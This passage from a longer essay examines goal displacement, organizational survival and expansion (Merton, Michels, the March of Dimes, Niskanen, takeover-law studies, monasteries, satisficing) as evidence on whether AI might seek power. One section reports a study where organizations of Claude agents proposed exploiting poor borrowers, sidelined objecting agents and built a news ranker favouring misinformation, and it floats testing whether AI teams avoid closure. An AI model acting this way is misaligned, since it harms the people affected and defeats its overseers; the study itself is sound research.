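The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of goal displacement in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, so it teaches them devotion to the rules and rewards them with promotion by seniority and a pension. To be safe, it instils more devotion than the work needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake. They apply them even to cases the rule-makers never imagined, where the habits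 that usually make the office efficient make it inefficient.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied in 1927 for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau decided that his time in Antarctica had broken his residence, because it could not assume that the expedition's base, Little America, was American soil. The bureau had a reason for caution, since a ruling on who owned part of Antarctica could have caused diplomatic trouble. But Congress is unlikely to have written the residence rule to keep out a man who was away on an American expedition.

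Merton attributed such behaviour more to officials' pride in their craft than to a desire to protect their own advantages. If he is right, displacement may have little to do with power. An official who applies a rule rigidly may even embarrass his bureau and weaken its support in Congress.

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, described a process that leads more directly to survival becoming an organization's goal. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), he belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 and used it as his main case. The party preached equality, so he could examine whether even its members ended up with rulers.

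Robert Michels thought that political parties come to depend on their leaders for practical reasons, which he set out in his 1911 book on parties, excerpted in *Oligarchy* (1966). Ten thousand members cannot meet to settle every dispute, so they choose delegates. The delegates' work becomes too complicated for amateurs, so the party trains and pays professionals. Of 141 students he counted at the party's school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Eventually the members feel they cannot manage without their leaders, who can exploit this by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after disagreeing with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

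Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and it became known as the iron law of oligarchy. Scholars still disagree about how strict a law he had in mind. In *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, May even reads him as saying that organization and democracy are compatible.

Leaders whom nobody can remove may still want the revolution they promised, so rule by a few does not by itself amount to goal displacement. But people who live off a party also have reason to avoid anything that might destroy it. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the party as having become an end in itself for its leaders rather than a means to revolution. In August 1914 its deputies voted to fund the war, and a refusal might well have led the government to ban the party. But many of them also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, so the vote fits Michels's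 theory without confirming it. The theory relies on officials' interest in their own careers, so it is fully compatible with the reductionist reading, on which members' motives explain everything.

The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes an organization that gave up part of its purpose in exchange for support. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region. The TVA had powerful opponents there, so to win local allies its directors handed much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an association of better-off farmers. The colleges defended the TVA, which had to defend them in return. It helped them resist other federal agencies that worked on soil conservation and with poorer farmers, and it abandoned a plan to keep broad strips of land around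 its reservoirs publicly owned.

Selznick called this co-optation, which means absorbing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to it. The colleges got real influence over policy. Selznick distinguished this from a more superficial kind of co-optation, in which local committees share only "the burdens of and responsibility for power" (quoted from the book by Loyola University Chicago).

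The TVA still built its dams and became the country's largest electric utility, so co-optation displaced some of its goals but may have protected others, which looks more like a bargain than a loss of purpose. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, puts more emphasis on conflict within the New Deal and on ruthless domination. If that is right, some of what Selznick attributed to the organization's need for support may have depended on which of its leaders won.

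### The polio foundation after the vaccine

The charity now called the March of Dimes is the standard example of an organization that outlived its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in January 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to lead the fight against polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. It used small donations from tens of millions of Americans to pay for research and patients' care, and it had 3,100 local chapters.

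O'Connor began to worry about success well before it came. According to Baghdady and Maddock's *Marching to a Different Mission* (2008), he realized in 1951, when Jonas Salk started developing a vaccine, that the foundation would sooner or later achieve its aim. He told Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, that he felt like the head of General Motors with a car about to be declared obsolete, and asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

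Glasser joined the foundation in 1953 and commissioned two sets of surveys. Gallup questioned 2,000 members of the public and the foundation's volunteers. Researchers from Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 other people. David Sills, one of the researchers, used the work in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. The surveys suggested that the foundation could probably take on other health problems if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class volunteers. O'Connor concluded that closing the foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

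Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new programme. One was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, because the foundation depended on small gifts from many donors. He also looked for needs that other national agencies were neglecting, and found 16, including alcoholism and juvenile delinquency.

On 12 April 1955, O'Connor announced that the vaccine worked. When asked what came next, he said mental health was the country's greatest single problem and the foundation was considering it. The health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled this in an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006). She had urged him to go ahead and never learned why he didn't.

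Baghdady and Maddock report that in November 1956, O'Connor and Glasser met in the Bahamas with Raymond Barrows, the executive director, and Thomas Rivers, who ran the virus research. They had a shortlist of four.

| Option | Main points in the discussion |
|---|---|
| Old age | A huge problem, but it looked like welfare, would not interest the chapters and had no clear path for research |
| Mental illness | Widespread, but the stigma would put off donors and there was little for volunteers to do |
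| Arthritis | It crippled children too, needed similar rehabilitation and might be caused by a virus |
| Birth defects | They crippled children too and needed similar rehabilitation |

The group chose arthritis and birth defects partly because of how the foundation could help patients. Its expertise in viruses would have been of little use against loneliness in old age. The group also considered how the choice could benefit the foundation, such as by keeping its volunteers busy and its donors interested.

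O'Connor announced the new programme in July 1958, and it went badly. People thought of arthritis as a normal part of ageing, and families often hid children with birth defects. Contributions had peaked at over $64 million in 1954 and then fell for a decade. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. At the launch the foundation had promised to care for those patients as long as they needed it, according to a report preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers. In 1960 O'Connor stopped the payments and ordered the chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund.

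That is the strongest evidence of displacement in this case, because the foundation cut off the people it was set up to help while it invested in a new cause. But the foundation could not pay their bills, and more research on diseases that crippled children was not a cynical use of the money. Polio also had not been eliminated. The Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil* puts American cases at 5,500 in 1957, down from an average of 38,700 a year in the early 1950s. Washburn Review's *People fail to take Salk vaccine shots* (1959) reported that O'Connor was still complaining in April 1959 that 98 million Americans had not had a single dose of the vaccine.

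The foundation came to concentrate on birth defects partly by elimination. It had discussed a merger with an existing arthritis charity, but the charity's chapters refused, and the two then competed and quarrelled. In 1964 O'Connor gave up the arthritis programme to a reorganized charity under a doctor from his own staff. Polio was under control, so only birth defects remained. Virginia Apgar, who had devised the standard test of a newborn's health, was already touring the country for the foundation to explain birth defects to the public. In 1965 contributions rose for the first time in ten years.

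### A movement that shrank and an alliance that didn't

The Townsend movement also tried to outlive its cause, with less success. In 1934 Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every retired person over 60, provided they spent it within the month. Clubs formed across the country and had perhaps two million members at their height. After Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 and the economy recovered, most of the members drifted away.

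In *Organizational Transformation* (1955), the sociologist Sheldon Messinger studied what was left of the Townsend movement. Its leaders still talked about the pension plan, but they put more and more of their effort into keeping the organization alive. They sold vitamins under the Townsend name to raise money, and many clubs became places to play cards. Messinger thought that leaders of declining movements tend to maintain the organization at the expense of its mission. The displacement is much clearer here than in the polio foundation's case, because selling vitamins was unrelated to the pensions people had joined to win. These efforts didn't save the organization, which had nearly disappeared by the time Townsend died in 1960.

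NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries formed in 1949, lost its main opponent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It stayed in operation, intervened in Bosnia and Kosovo, and began to admit former Soviet allies. The political scientist Celeste Wallander argued in 2000 that the alliance lasted because its joint command and planning procedures were useful for more than deterring a Soviet attack.

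NATO may still have had its original purpose after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its treaty commits the members to defend one another and never mentions the Soviet Union, and several governments wanted protection against a hostile Russia long before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Any member could leave with a year's notice, but none did in the decade after 1991. NATO's staff may have wanted it to continue, but the choices of its member governments are enough to explain why it did.

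### Counting the organizations that ended

Writers on this subject often cite the March of Dimes and NATO because both lasted. An organization that finished its work and closed leaves no later history to explain. Finding out how unusual the survivors are requires starting with a list of organizations and counting how many ended.

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman traced 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923, mostly bureaus inside the cabinet departments. He found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis found much lower survival in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which covered agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 62% of them were gone.

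Kaufman's figure implies that about 0.3% of agencies ended each year. Lewis's implies more than 4% a year, if new agencies appeared at a steady pace in his period. Part of the gap comes from Kaufman's method of comparing two dates, because an agency that began in 1933 and closed in 1943 never appears in his data. His bureaus had also already survived until 1923, many of them for decades. Lewis included agencies that presidents and department heads had created on their own authority, which are easier to close. Kaufman also counted an organization as alive if he could still identify it after a change of name or department, while Lewis's terminations include reorganizations in which a successor took over some of the work.

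Two studies of international organizations share a problem of definition. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined about 70 economic organizations over the period since the Second World War. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covered more than 500 intergovernmental organizations from 1815 onward.

| Study | What counted as an end | Result |
|---|---|---|
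| Kaufman | The organization was no longer identifiable | 15% ended in 50 years |
| Lewis | Closure, or replacement in a reorganization | 62% ended by 1997 |
| Gray | Activity had essentially stopped | About 10% dead and 38% "zombies" |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Dissolution, expiry or replacement by a successor | More than a third ended by 2015 |

The international organizations Gray calls zombies still hold meetings and employ staff but make no progress towards their official goals. Counting only formal dissolutions would class them as survivors. Her figures suggest that more international organizations become zombies than close.

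So the idea that public organizations almost never die is wrong, or at least true only of old bureaus in large departments. But none of these studies recorded whether an organization had achieved its purpose, so they can't be used to test goal displacement. That would take a list of organizations that had finished their work, including those that closed by choice, showing how many closed, how many found another purpose and how many continued without one. Without such a list, nobody can say whether the polio foundation's decision was typical.

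### Who wanted the organization to continue

Even if organizations often survived after achieving their goals, this would not show that they want to survive. Members, donors or clients may keep an organization going because they find it useful. The polio foundation had thousands of trained volunteers and a national fundraising system, which would have taken years to rebuild. Several other health agencies invited it to take over their work. Eleanor Roosevelt, the founder's widow, wrote in her newspaper column in January 1958 that she was delighted the foundation saw its achievements as a beginning.

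Some organizations survive even though hardly anyone wants them to. Governments that belong to one of Gray's zombies may find it easier to pay a small annual fee than to negotiate its closure. Lewis found that a change in political control was one of the main reasons American agencies ended, which suggests that many had lasted because the politicians in charge liked them or had no strong reason to close them.

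An organization's response to losing its supporters is more informative. If the polio foundation had survived only because donors found it useful, it should have shrunk towards nothing as they stopped giving. Instead it raised money for research, merged chapters, dropped patient care, gave up its work on arthritis and tried again with a narrower cause. The foundation pursued its own survival for about ten years, trying other means whenever one failed.

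It is harder to say whether the goal was the foundation's or O'Connor's. Baghdady and Maddock call him an autocrat, and he was in charge from 1938 until his death in 1972, so he led the foundation throughout its struggle to survive. It has lasted more than fifty years since then, but donations were growing again before he died, and a charity with willing donors can survive under almost any leader.

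## Whether members' personal ambition explains expansion

Basil O'Connor led the polio foundation throughout its struggle to survive, so the struggle may have been mostly his rather than the foundation's. A reductionist can explain expansion the same way, by saying that companies grow because executives want a bigger company to run and agencies grow because officials want a bigger budget.

This objection to the argument from organizations combines three claims that need different evidence. The energy claim is that members' drives supply the effort, since nobody would open a new branch if nobody at the firm wanted money, rank or approval. The direction claim is that the same drives explain why the effort goes into expansion rather than something else. The necessity claim is that an organization whose members had no such drives would not expand at all.

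Members' ambition can supply the effort behind an organization's actions without determining whether it expands. If a supermarket chain promotes managers who open shops, ambitious managers will open shops. If it promotes managers who cut costs, the same people will close the weakest shops. They are equally ambitious in both cases, so their ambition can't explain why the chain grows in one and shrinks in the other. Anyone who reduces an organization's expansion to its members' ambition has to show that ambition does explain this difference. Anyone who infers that AI will not seek power because it did not evolve has to show something else, that power-seeking requires evolved drives.

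### Executives who prefer size to profit

Economists developed the direction claim in most detail for large companies, whose managers usually own few of the shares. William Baumol suggested in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that such managers try to maximize sales, as long as profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a furniture maker can sell Q tables a week at a price of 100 − Q dollars, and each table costs $40 to make. It earns its highest profit, $900, by selling 30 tables at $70. If the shareholders accept a profit of $800, the managers can cut the price to $60 and sell 40 tables, which raises revenue from $2,100 to $2,400.

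Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964), thought managers cared more about growth than about current size. In his account, if a company expands beyond the point that suits its shareholders, its share price will fall, and an outsider can buy it cheaply and dismiss the managers. Managers therefore expand the company as fast as they can without provoking a takeover.

Michael Jensen argued in a 1986 article that managers often spend free cash flow on growth when shareholders would rather receive it. He defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Growth gives managers more to control and creates senior posts for their subordinates. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which became very rich when prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring when the returns no longer justified it, and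 bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon went into office equipment. Jensen recommended debt because managers can't postpone interest payments as they can dividends.

Larger firms also pay their executives more, which gives executives a simple reason to want growth. George Baker, Jensen and Kevin Murphy reported in 1988 that a firm 10% larger than another typically paid its chief executive about 3% more. At that rate, a firm twice the size pays about 23% more. Henry Tosi and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in 2000 and found that firm size accounted for over 40% of the variation in chief executives' pay, and performance for less than 5%.

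Comparisons of pay across firms of different sizes don't show that an executive can get a raise by making the firm bigger. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that the largest firms gain most from a slightly better manager and therefore outbid the others for talent. Pay would then rise with size even if no board rewarded growth. Better evidence comes from following the same companies through a merger. A 2001 study of large American banks by Richard Bliss and Richard Rosen found that the chief executive's pay usually rose after a merger, even when the merger had lowered the share price.

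Some executives profit from expansion that harms their shareholders, but how much they profit depends on what the board chooses to reward. If a bank tied pay to its share price alone, an equally greedy chief executive would have a reason to turn down a merger that would lower that price.

### Officials who want bigger budgets

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, applied similar reasoning to government in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He thought most of what officials want, such as salary, reputation, power and patronage, increases with their agency's budget. They also know what the agency's work really costs, while the legislature that funds it does not.

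Suppose a coastguard's patrol boats each cost $12 million a year to run, and the legislature values a fleet of Q boats at 20Q − Q² million dollars a year.

| Patrol boats | Value to the legislature ($m) | True cost ($m) | Net benefit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| 6 | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| 8 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how a bureau in Niskanen's model gets its way by exaggerating the cost of producing less than it wants to. For example, a coastguard might want eight boats, the largest fleet the legislature would still fund, when four would be best for the public. If it claims that four boats would cost $70 million, and inflates its figures for other small fleets in the same way, the legislature will see eight as the only size worth having. With values and costs of this form, the agency ends up twice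 as large as it should be.

Tests have given the model limited support. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an assessment of Niskanen's work on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, calls the record mixed and adds that the model is hard to test because researchers have to make an assumption about how closely the legislature supervises the agency. The model predicts that an agency's budget will fall when its costs rise. If each boat cost $13 million, the largest fleet the coastguard could justify would be seven, and its budget would fall from $96 million to $91 million. Studies of public spending have generally found the opposite, with governments spending more on a service when it becomes more expensive.

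The assumption about officials' rewards is doubtful too. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the salaries of American federal employees depended very little on whether their agency was growing. Niskanen himself later thought that officials care mainly about the discretionary part of the budget, the part that exceeds the minimum cost of the work. An official who wants that money might prefer a small agency with generous funding to a large one with no money to spare. The economist John Quiggin went further in 1987, arguing that in important areas the evidence contradicts the assumption that people act selfishly in politics.

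The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered a rival account, most fully in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), in which officials are still self-interested but want different things. He divided an agency's budget by who ends up with the money. The core budget pays for the agency's own staff and offices, while the rest goes to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies. When a pensions ministry pays out another billion, its senior officials get more work and hardly any advantage. They would prefer a small office near the minister with interesting work and clever colleagues, so they try to move routine tasks and the staff who perform them elsewhere, a strategy Dunleavy called bureau-shaping.

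From 1988 the British government moved most of its civil servants out of the central ministries into separate executive agencies, and senior officials put up little resistance. This is hard to explain if senior officials wanted to command as many people as possible. It fits Dunleavy's account better, although the reform was the policy of Margaret Thatcher's government and the officials may just have gone along with it.

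If Dunleavy is right, self-interest can lead officials to shrink their own ministry. The energy claim would still be true of them, but a reductionist could no longer infer expansion from officials' ambition. The reductionist would also have to know which parts of the budget benefit officials, and that depends on how the ministry works.

### When executives became harder to dismiss

Marris's theory predicts that managers who no longer fear a takeover will expand. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using laws that thirty American states passed between 1985 and 1991. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed money to buy a company against its managers' wishes, then sold parts of it to repay the loan. The new laws made this difficult by blocking mergers and large asset sales between raider and target for three to five years if the raider had bought a large stake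 without the board's prior approval.

A state's economy might change at the same time as its law, which would distort a before-and-after comparison of its companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore compared factories in the same area whose owners were incorporated in different states, since a law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a New York factory whose owner was incorporated in Delaware gained protection, while a nearby factory whose owner was incorporated in California did not. The two economists used census records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

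| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| Wages in head offices and similar sites | Up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | Down about 2 percentage points, from 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | Down about 2 percentage points, from 6.5% |
| Firm's plants, capital, employment and output | No clear change |
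| Return on capital | Down almost 1 percentage point |

The managers built and bought fewer plants, whereas empire builders would have used their freedom to add more. They also closed and sold fewer, so their firms stayed about the same size. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing a factory means confronting a union and laying people off, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting colleagues. Managers may have paid higher wages to keep the peace with their workers. The only sign of empire building was that office employment rose by roughly a tenth. Bertrand and Mullainathan had earlier found, in *Corporate Governance and Executive Pay* (1999), that protected chief executives also paid themselves more.

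If that is correct, it damages the direction claim more than Dunleavy's theory does. A dislike of conflict is as much a part of human psychology as a love of rank, and here it seems to have had the stronger effect. The result concerns average managers, however, and some managers certainly do build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention an older study of acquisitions that found investors reacted worst to purchases by managers who owned few shares. A study of acquirers will naturally include more empire builders than a study of all firms.

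Lawyers doubt that anti-takeover laws protected anyone. Catan and Kahan (2014), in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, point out that most companies already had a stronger defence, the poison pill. Once a raider's stake passes a set limit, the pill lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a steep discount, which makes the raider's stake worth much less. A board can adopt one at short notice without asking shareholders, and Catan and Kahan write that no raider has ever acquired a company with the modern version in place. Most managers were therefore about as safe before the laws as after. When Catan and Kahan corrected the errors they found in three such studies, the effects vanished.

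The statistical evidence is also open to doubt. About half of public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a comparison between states partly compares one state with all the others. Spamann (2019), in *On Inference When Using State Corporate Laws for Identification*, ran a standard test on laws invented at random. About 5% of them should have appeared to have a significant effect at the 5% level, but 21% did. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results were similar when they excluded Delaware's companies. But Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, used newer methods to re-examine a wide range of outcomes from earlier studies and found little evidence that the laws reliably affected them.

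Some researchers still defend using these laws as evidence. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, agree that many published results depend on ignoring other takeover defences and court rulings, but they think the laws gave some firms extra protection. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell only where firms faced weak competition, and that wages and overheads rose there, as the quiet-life account predicts. Their study relied on the same laws, so much the same criticism applies to it.

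The quiet-life result is therefore a serious possibility but has not been established. If the laws protected nobody, the lack of expansion is not evidence of what managers want, so it neither supports the idea that they prefer a quiet life nor counts against Marris.

A much smaller study, published in 1994 by Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, avoids the problem of the laws. They looked at eleven companies that had received a large sum from winning or settling a lawsuit, although their business prospects had not improved. Most of these companies kept the money, and many spent it on acquisitions that later failed. The three economists thought the managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in charge. This supports the reductionist reading better than anything in the takeover studies, though eleven companies are too few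 to represent firms in general.

### Rich monasteries and poor monks

Medieval monasteries are a useful test of whether organizations grow rich because their members want to be rich. Executives can take home some of what their company earns, but monks officially could not. The Rule of St Benedict, which most Western monasteries followed, forbade a monk to own anything, even a book or a pen. The monastery itself could own land, and it never had to divide an estate among heirs.

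The Cistercians are the most striking case. They broke away in 1098 to live more simply, settled on poor, remote land and at first refused to live on rents. They recruited lay brothers, who took vows but spent most of their time on manual work. This gave the order cheap, committed labour on land well suited to sheep. Donors gave more land in return for prayers, and the monks spent little on themselves, so the houses had money to buy more. By the thirteenth century, English Cistercian houses such as Fountains and Rievaulx were major exporters of wool. Around 1190 the order's abbots tried to ban further purchases of land, partly because people complained that the Cistercians were always acquiring more.

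Greed for private property is a poor explanation of how the Cistercians became rich, since the rules that kept individual monks poor also helped make their monasteries wealthy. The donors' wish to be saved, collective ownership and frugality explain much of this wealth, and none of these was a desire for a larger order. The direction claim fails here if it refers to the monks' wish for personal wealth.

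But an abbot who had taken a vow of poverty could still enjoy his rank and take pride in a magnificent church. The vow also became easier to live with in later centuries. The historian Barbara Harvey calculated from the accounts of Westminster Abbey, a rich Benedictine house, that around 1500 each monk's allowance of food and drink on an ordinary day came to about 6,000 calories, though the monks left much of it for servants and the poor. Monasteries therefore show that an organization can accumulate wealth when its members cannot own it, but not what would happen if the members wanted nothing for themselves.

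### People who compete harder in groups

Psychologists can also examine the direction claim by giving the same choice to individuals and to groups. They often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the group version, each side's members usually discuss the choice and make it together.

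In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were. They attributed the difference to greater fear and greed between groups. In one of the studies, published in 1994 and summarized in University of Oregon course notes, the gap stayed roughly constant over six rounds and also appeared when three groups played instead of two.

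A person who would cooperate when acting alone may help choose to exploit others when acting as a member of a group. Psychologists suggest this happens because members encourage one another to look after their own side and nobody has to take the blame personally.

A reductionist can accept these findings, because fear and greed are still feelings that members have. On this view, groups bring out drives that people keep in check when acting alone, perhaps because our ancestors fought in groups. Most of the experiments also used small groups of students who had just met and would soon part, and these groups had no charter, careers or budget. The experiments are therefore better evidence that group decisions differ from individual ones than that organizations seek to grow.

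### Organizations without human members

An organization made entirely of AI agents has no employees who want promotion. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built such organizations from language models and compared them with single agents running the same model. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly studied.

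They used twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Ten were requests to a consulting firm, modelled on cases in which American federal agencies had penalized companies. In one, a bank whose most profitable borrowers were often poor or from minority groups asked how to increase its lending profits by 25%. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

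In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and an instruction to imagine the colleagues' discussion before writing. Other language models then graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, using an ethics rubric based on the published document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

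Organizations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals that scored about 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics than a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the bank, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans and financial education. An organization proposed looking for profitable customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

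Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics scores. The gap was 2.92 points on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, and 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded every refusal, so refusals accounted for only about 22% of it. The researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave the organizations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. That gap was smaller than the one the AI graders found on the same proposals, but in the same direction.

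The transcripts suggest how it happened. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections tended to ignore ethical limits that their instructions did not mention. When some agents objected, others stopped emailing them and carried on. In one run of the news project, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of that system's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's.

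The effect varies by model and task. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format. The human ratings are also limited because the raters were not ethicists and only one person judged each proposal.

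The same model behaved differently when the researchers organized copies of it into a firm, even though no agent stood to gain a salary or a promotion. Division of labour and ignored objections, both familiar from human companies, were enough to change what the group produced. This is evidence that an organization can act worse than its members for reasons other than their ambition.

The study is not evidence that AI organizations seek power. It measured departures from a specification, and a proposal to exploit poor borrowers on a client's behalf doesn't increase the consultancy's own resources or help it survive. The researchers set the business goals in their instructions. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes many examples of consultants pleasing clients. Even a team of agents that tried to expand might be imitating people, who have evolved drives.

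### Which claim survives

All organizations made of people depend on somebody's motives for their energy, but those motives may be piety, fear or a wish to avoid trouble as easily as ambition.

Members' personal ambition explains expansion in some organizations, such as a company whose chief executive buys rivals because he wants to run something larger, but it does not explain expansion in general. Self-interested officials may prefer a small ministry, frugal monks can end up with huge estates, and executives respond to whatever their boards reward. Organizations' pursuit of growth, survival and influence is therefore not merely their members' evolved ambition, although the best-known evidence about managers is disputed.

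People also design the pay schemes and the rules, and shareholders want profits for ordinary human reasons, so a reductionist could still attribute a firm's expansion to evolved drives. But this moves the explanation from the organization's members to whoever set its goals, and people set goals for AI systems too. If a firm's expansion counts as a product of evolved drives because its investors have them, so would the expansion of an AI system built to make money. The objection would no longer give a reason to expect AI systems to behave differently from firms.

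Nobody has properly tested the necessity claim, because every human organization has members with evolved drives. Teams of AI agents make a partial test possible. Researchers could give a team a modest goal unrelated to growth, let it control money over a long period, and see whether it builds up reserves or tries to avoid being closed, then repeat the test with many other goals. If the team did seek power, they would still have to find out whether it had reasoned that power was useful or had learned the behavior from human writing.

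## Organizations that settle for good enough

Tarsney's random agents always choose the option with the highest expected utility, and a little more money or influence nearly always raises it. Few organizations choose that way. A parish council with a leaking roof stops looking for a roofer once it finds one who is competent and affordable. If most organizations behave like the council, they may seek power only up to a limit.

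### The house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described a house seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is high enough, without waiting to see if someone else would pay $25,000. Simon soon called this satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough. The level of performance at which the search stops is called the aspiration level.

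Simon showed that the best price to hold out for on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and carrying on. Calculating this requires knowing the probability of every possible offer on every later day. A seller who doesn't know these probabilities will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

Aspiration levels tend to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A decision-maker who finds nothing good enough can also widen the search, and Simon thought more persistent decision-makers rely more on doing so. A brewery that misses its sales target might lower the target or start exporting. If it starts exporting, it is pursuing its goal by other means, even though it will stop when it reaches the target.

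### A coalition held together by slack

Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things from it. The economist Robert Gibbons traces the idea of the firm as a coalition to a 1962 paper by March, and stresses that in Cyert and March's theory the conflict within a firm stays unresolved.

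Cyert and March explained how bargaining within the coalition produces targets for sales, stock and profit that guide the firm's later decisions. On List and Pettit's account, those targets could count as the firm's goals because they guide its decisions, although Cyert and March seemed to deny group agency when they wrote that individuals have goals and collectivities do not.

A coalition whose members never agree on what faster delivery is worth has no single quantity to maximize, so it attends to its goals one at a time. When customers of a furniture maker complain about late deliveries, its managers build up stock. When the finance director later complains that the stock ties up cash, they reduce it. Managers start searching for a solution when the firm misses a target, look first near the symptom (in the sales department, if sales have fallen), and stop when the firm meets the target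 again.

The coalition holds together partly because its members usually get more than they need to stay. Cyert and March used the term "organizational slack" for the difference between a firm's resources and the payments it has to make to keep its members. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million a year. To stay, its staff need at least $55 million in total, its suppliers $25 million and its shareholders $10 million. The remaining $10 million is slack, which the firm might spend on higher wages, larger dividends and a comfortable head office.

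If income falls to $94 million, the firm can cut $6 million of these extras without losing anyone. If it falls to $88 million, somebody has to accept less than they could get elsewhere, and the members can no longer avoid a fight. Augier (2009) notes in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* that slack also affects how a firm searches for improvements. A firm with money to spare can afford projects that nobody urgently needs.

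Slack protects a firm much as a reserve fund protects a charity, but the firm spends most of its slack on its members as it arises. The managers in the quiet-life study may have done this by raising wages to avoid conflict. A firm that spends money this way has less left to buy rivals.

### Rivals who keep moving the target

Cyert and March also proposed a rule for how aspiration levels change. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write it as

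A(t) = a₁A(t − 1) + a₂P(t − 1) + a₃C(t − 1)

where A is the firm's aspiration level, P is its own performance, C is the performance of comparable firms, and the three weights add up to one.

Suppose a chain of bakeries aimed for sales of $100 million last year and reached $90 million. If it has no comparable rivals, we can give its old target and its past sales a weight of 0.5 each, which makes the new target $95 million. Whenever sales are below target, the managers look for ways to increase them, and they stop looking when sales reach the target. Once sales reach $95 million, the target stays at $95 million every year.

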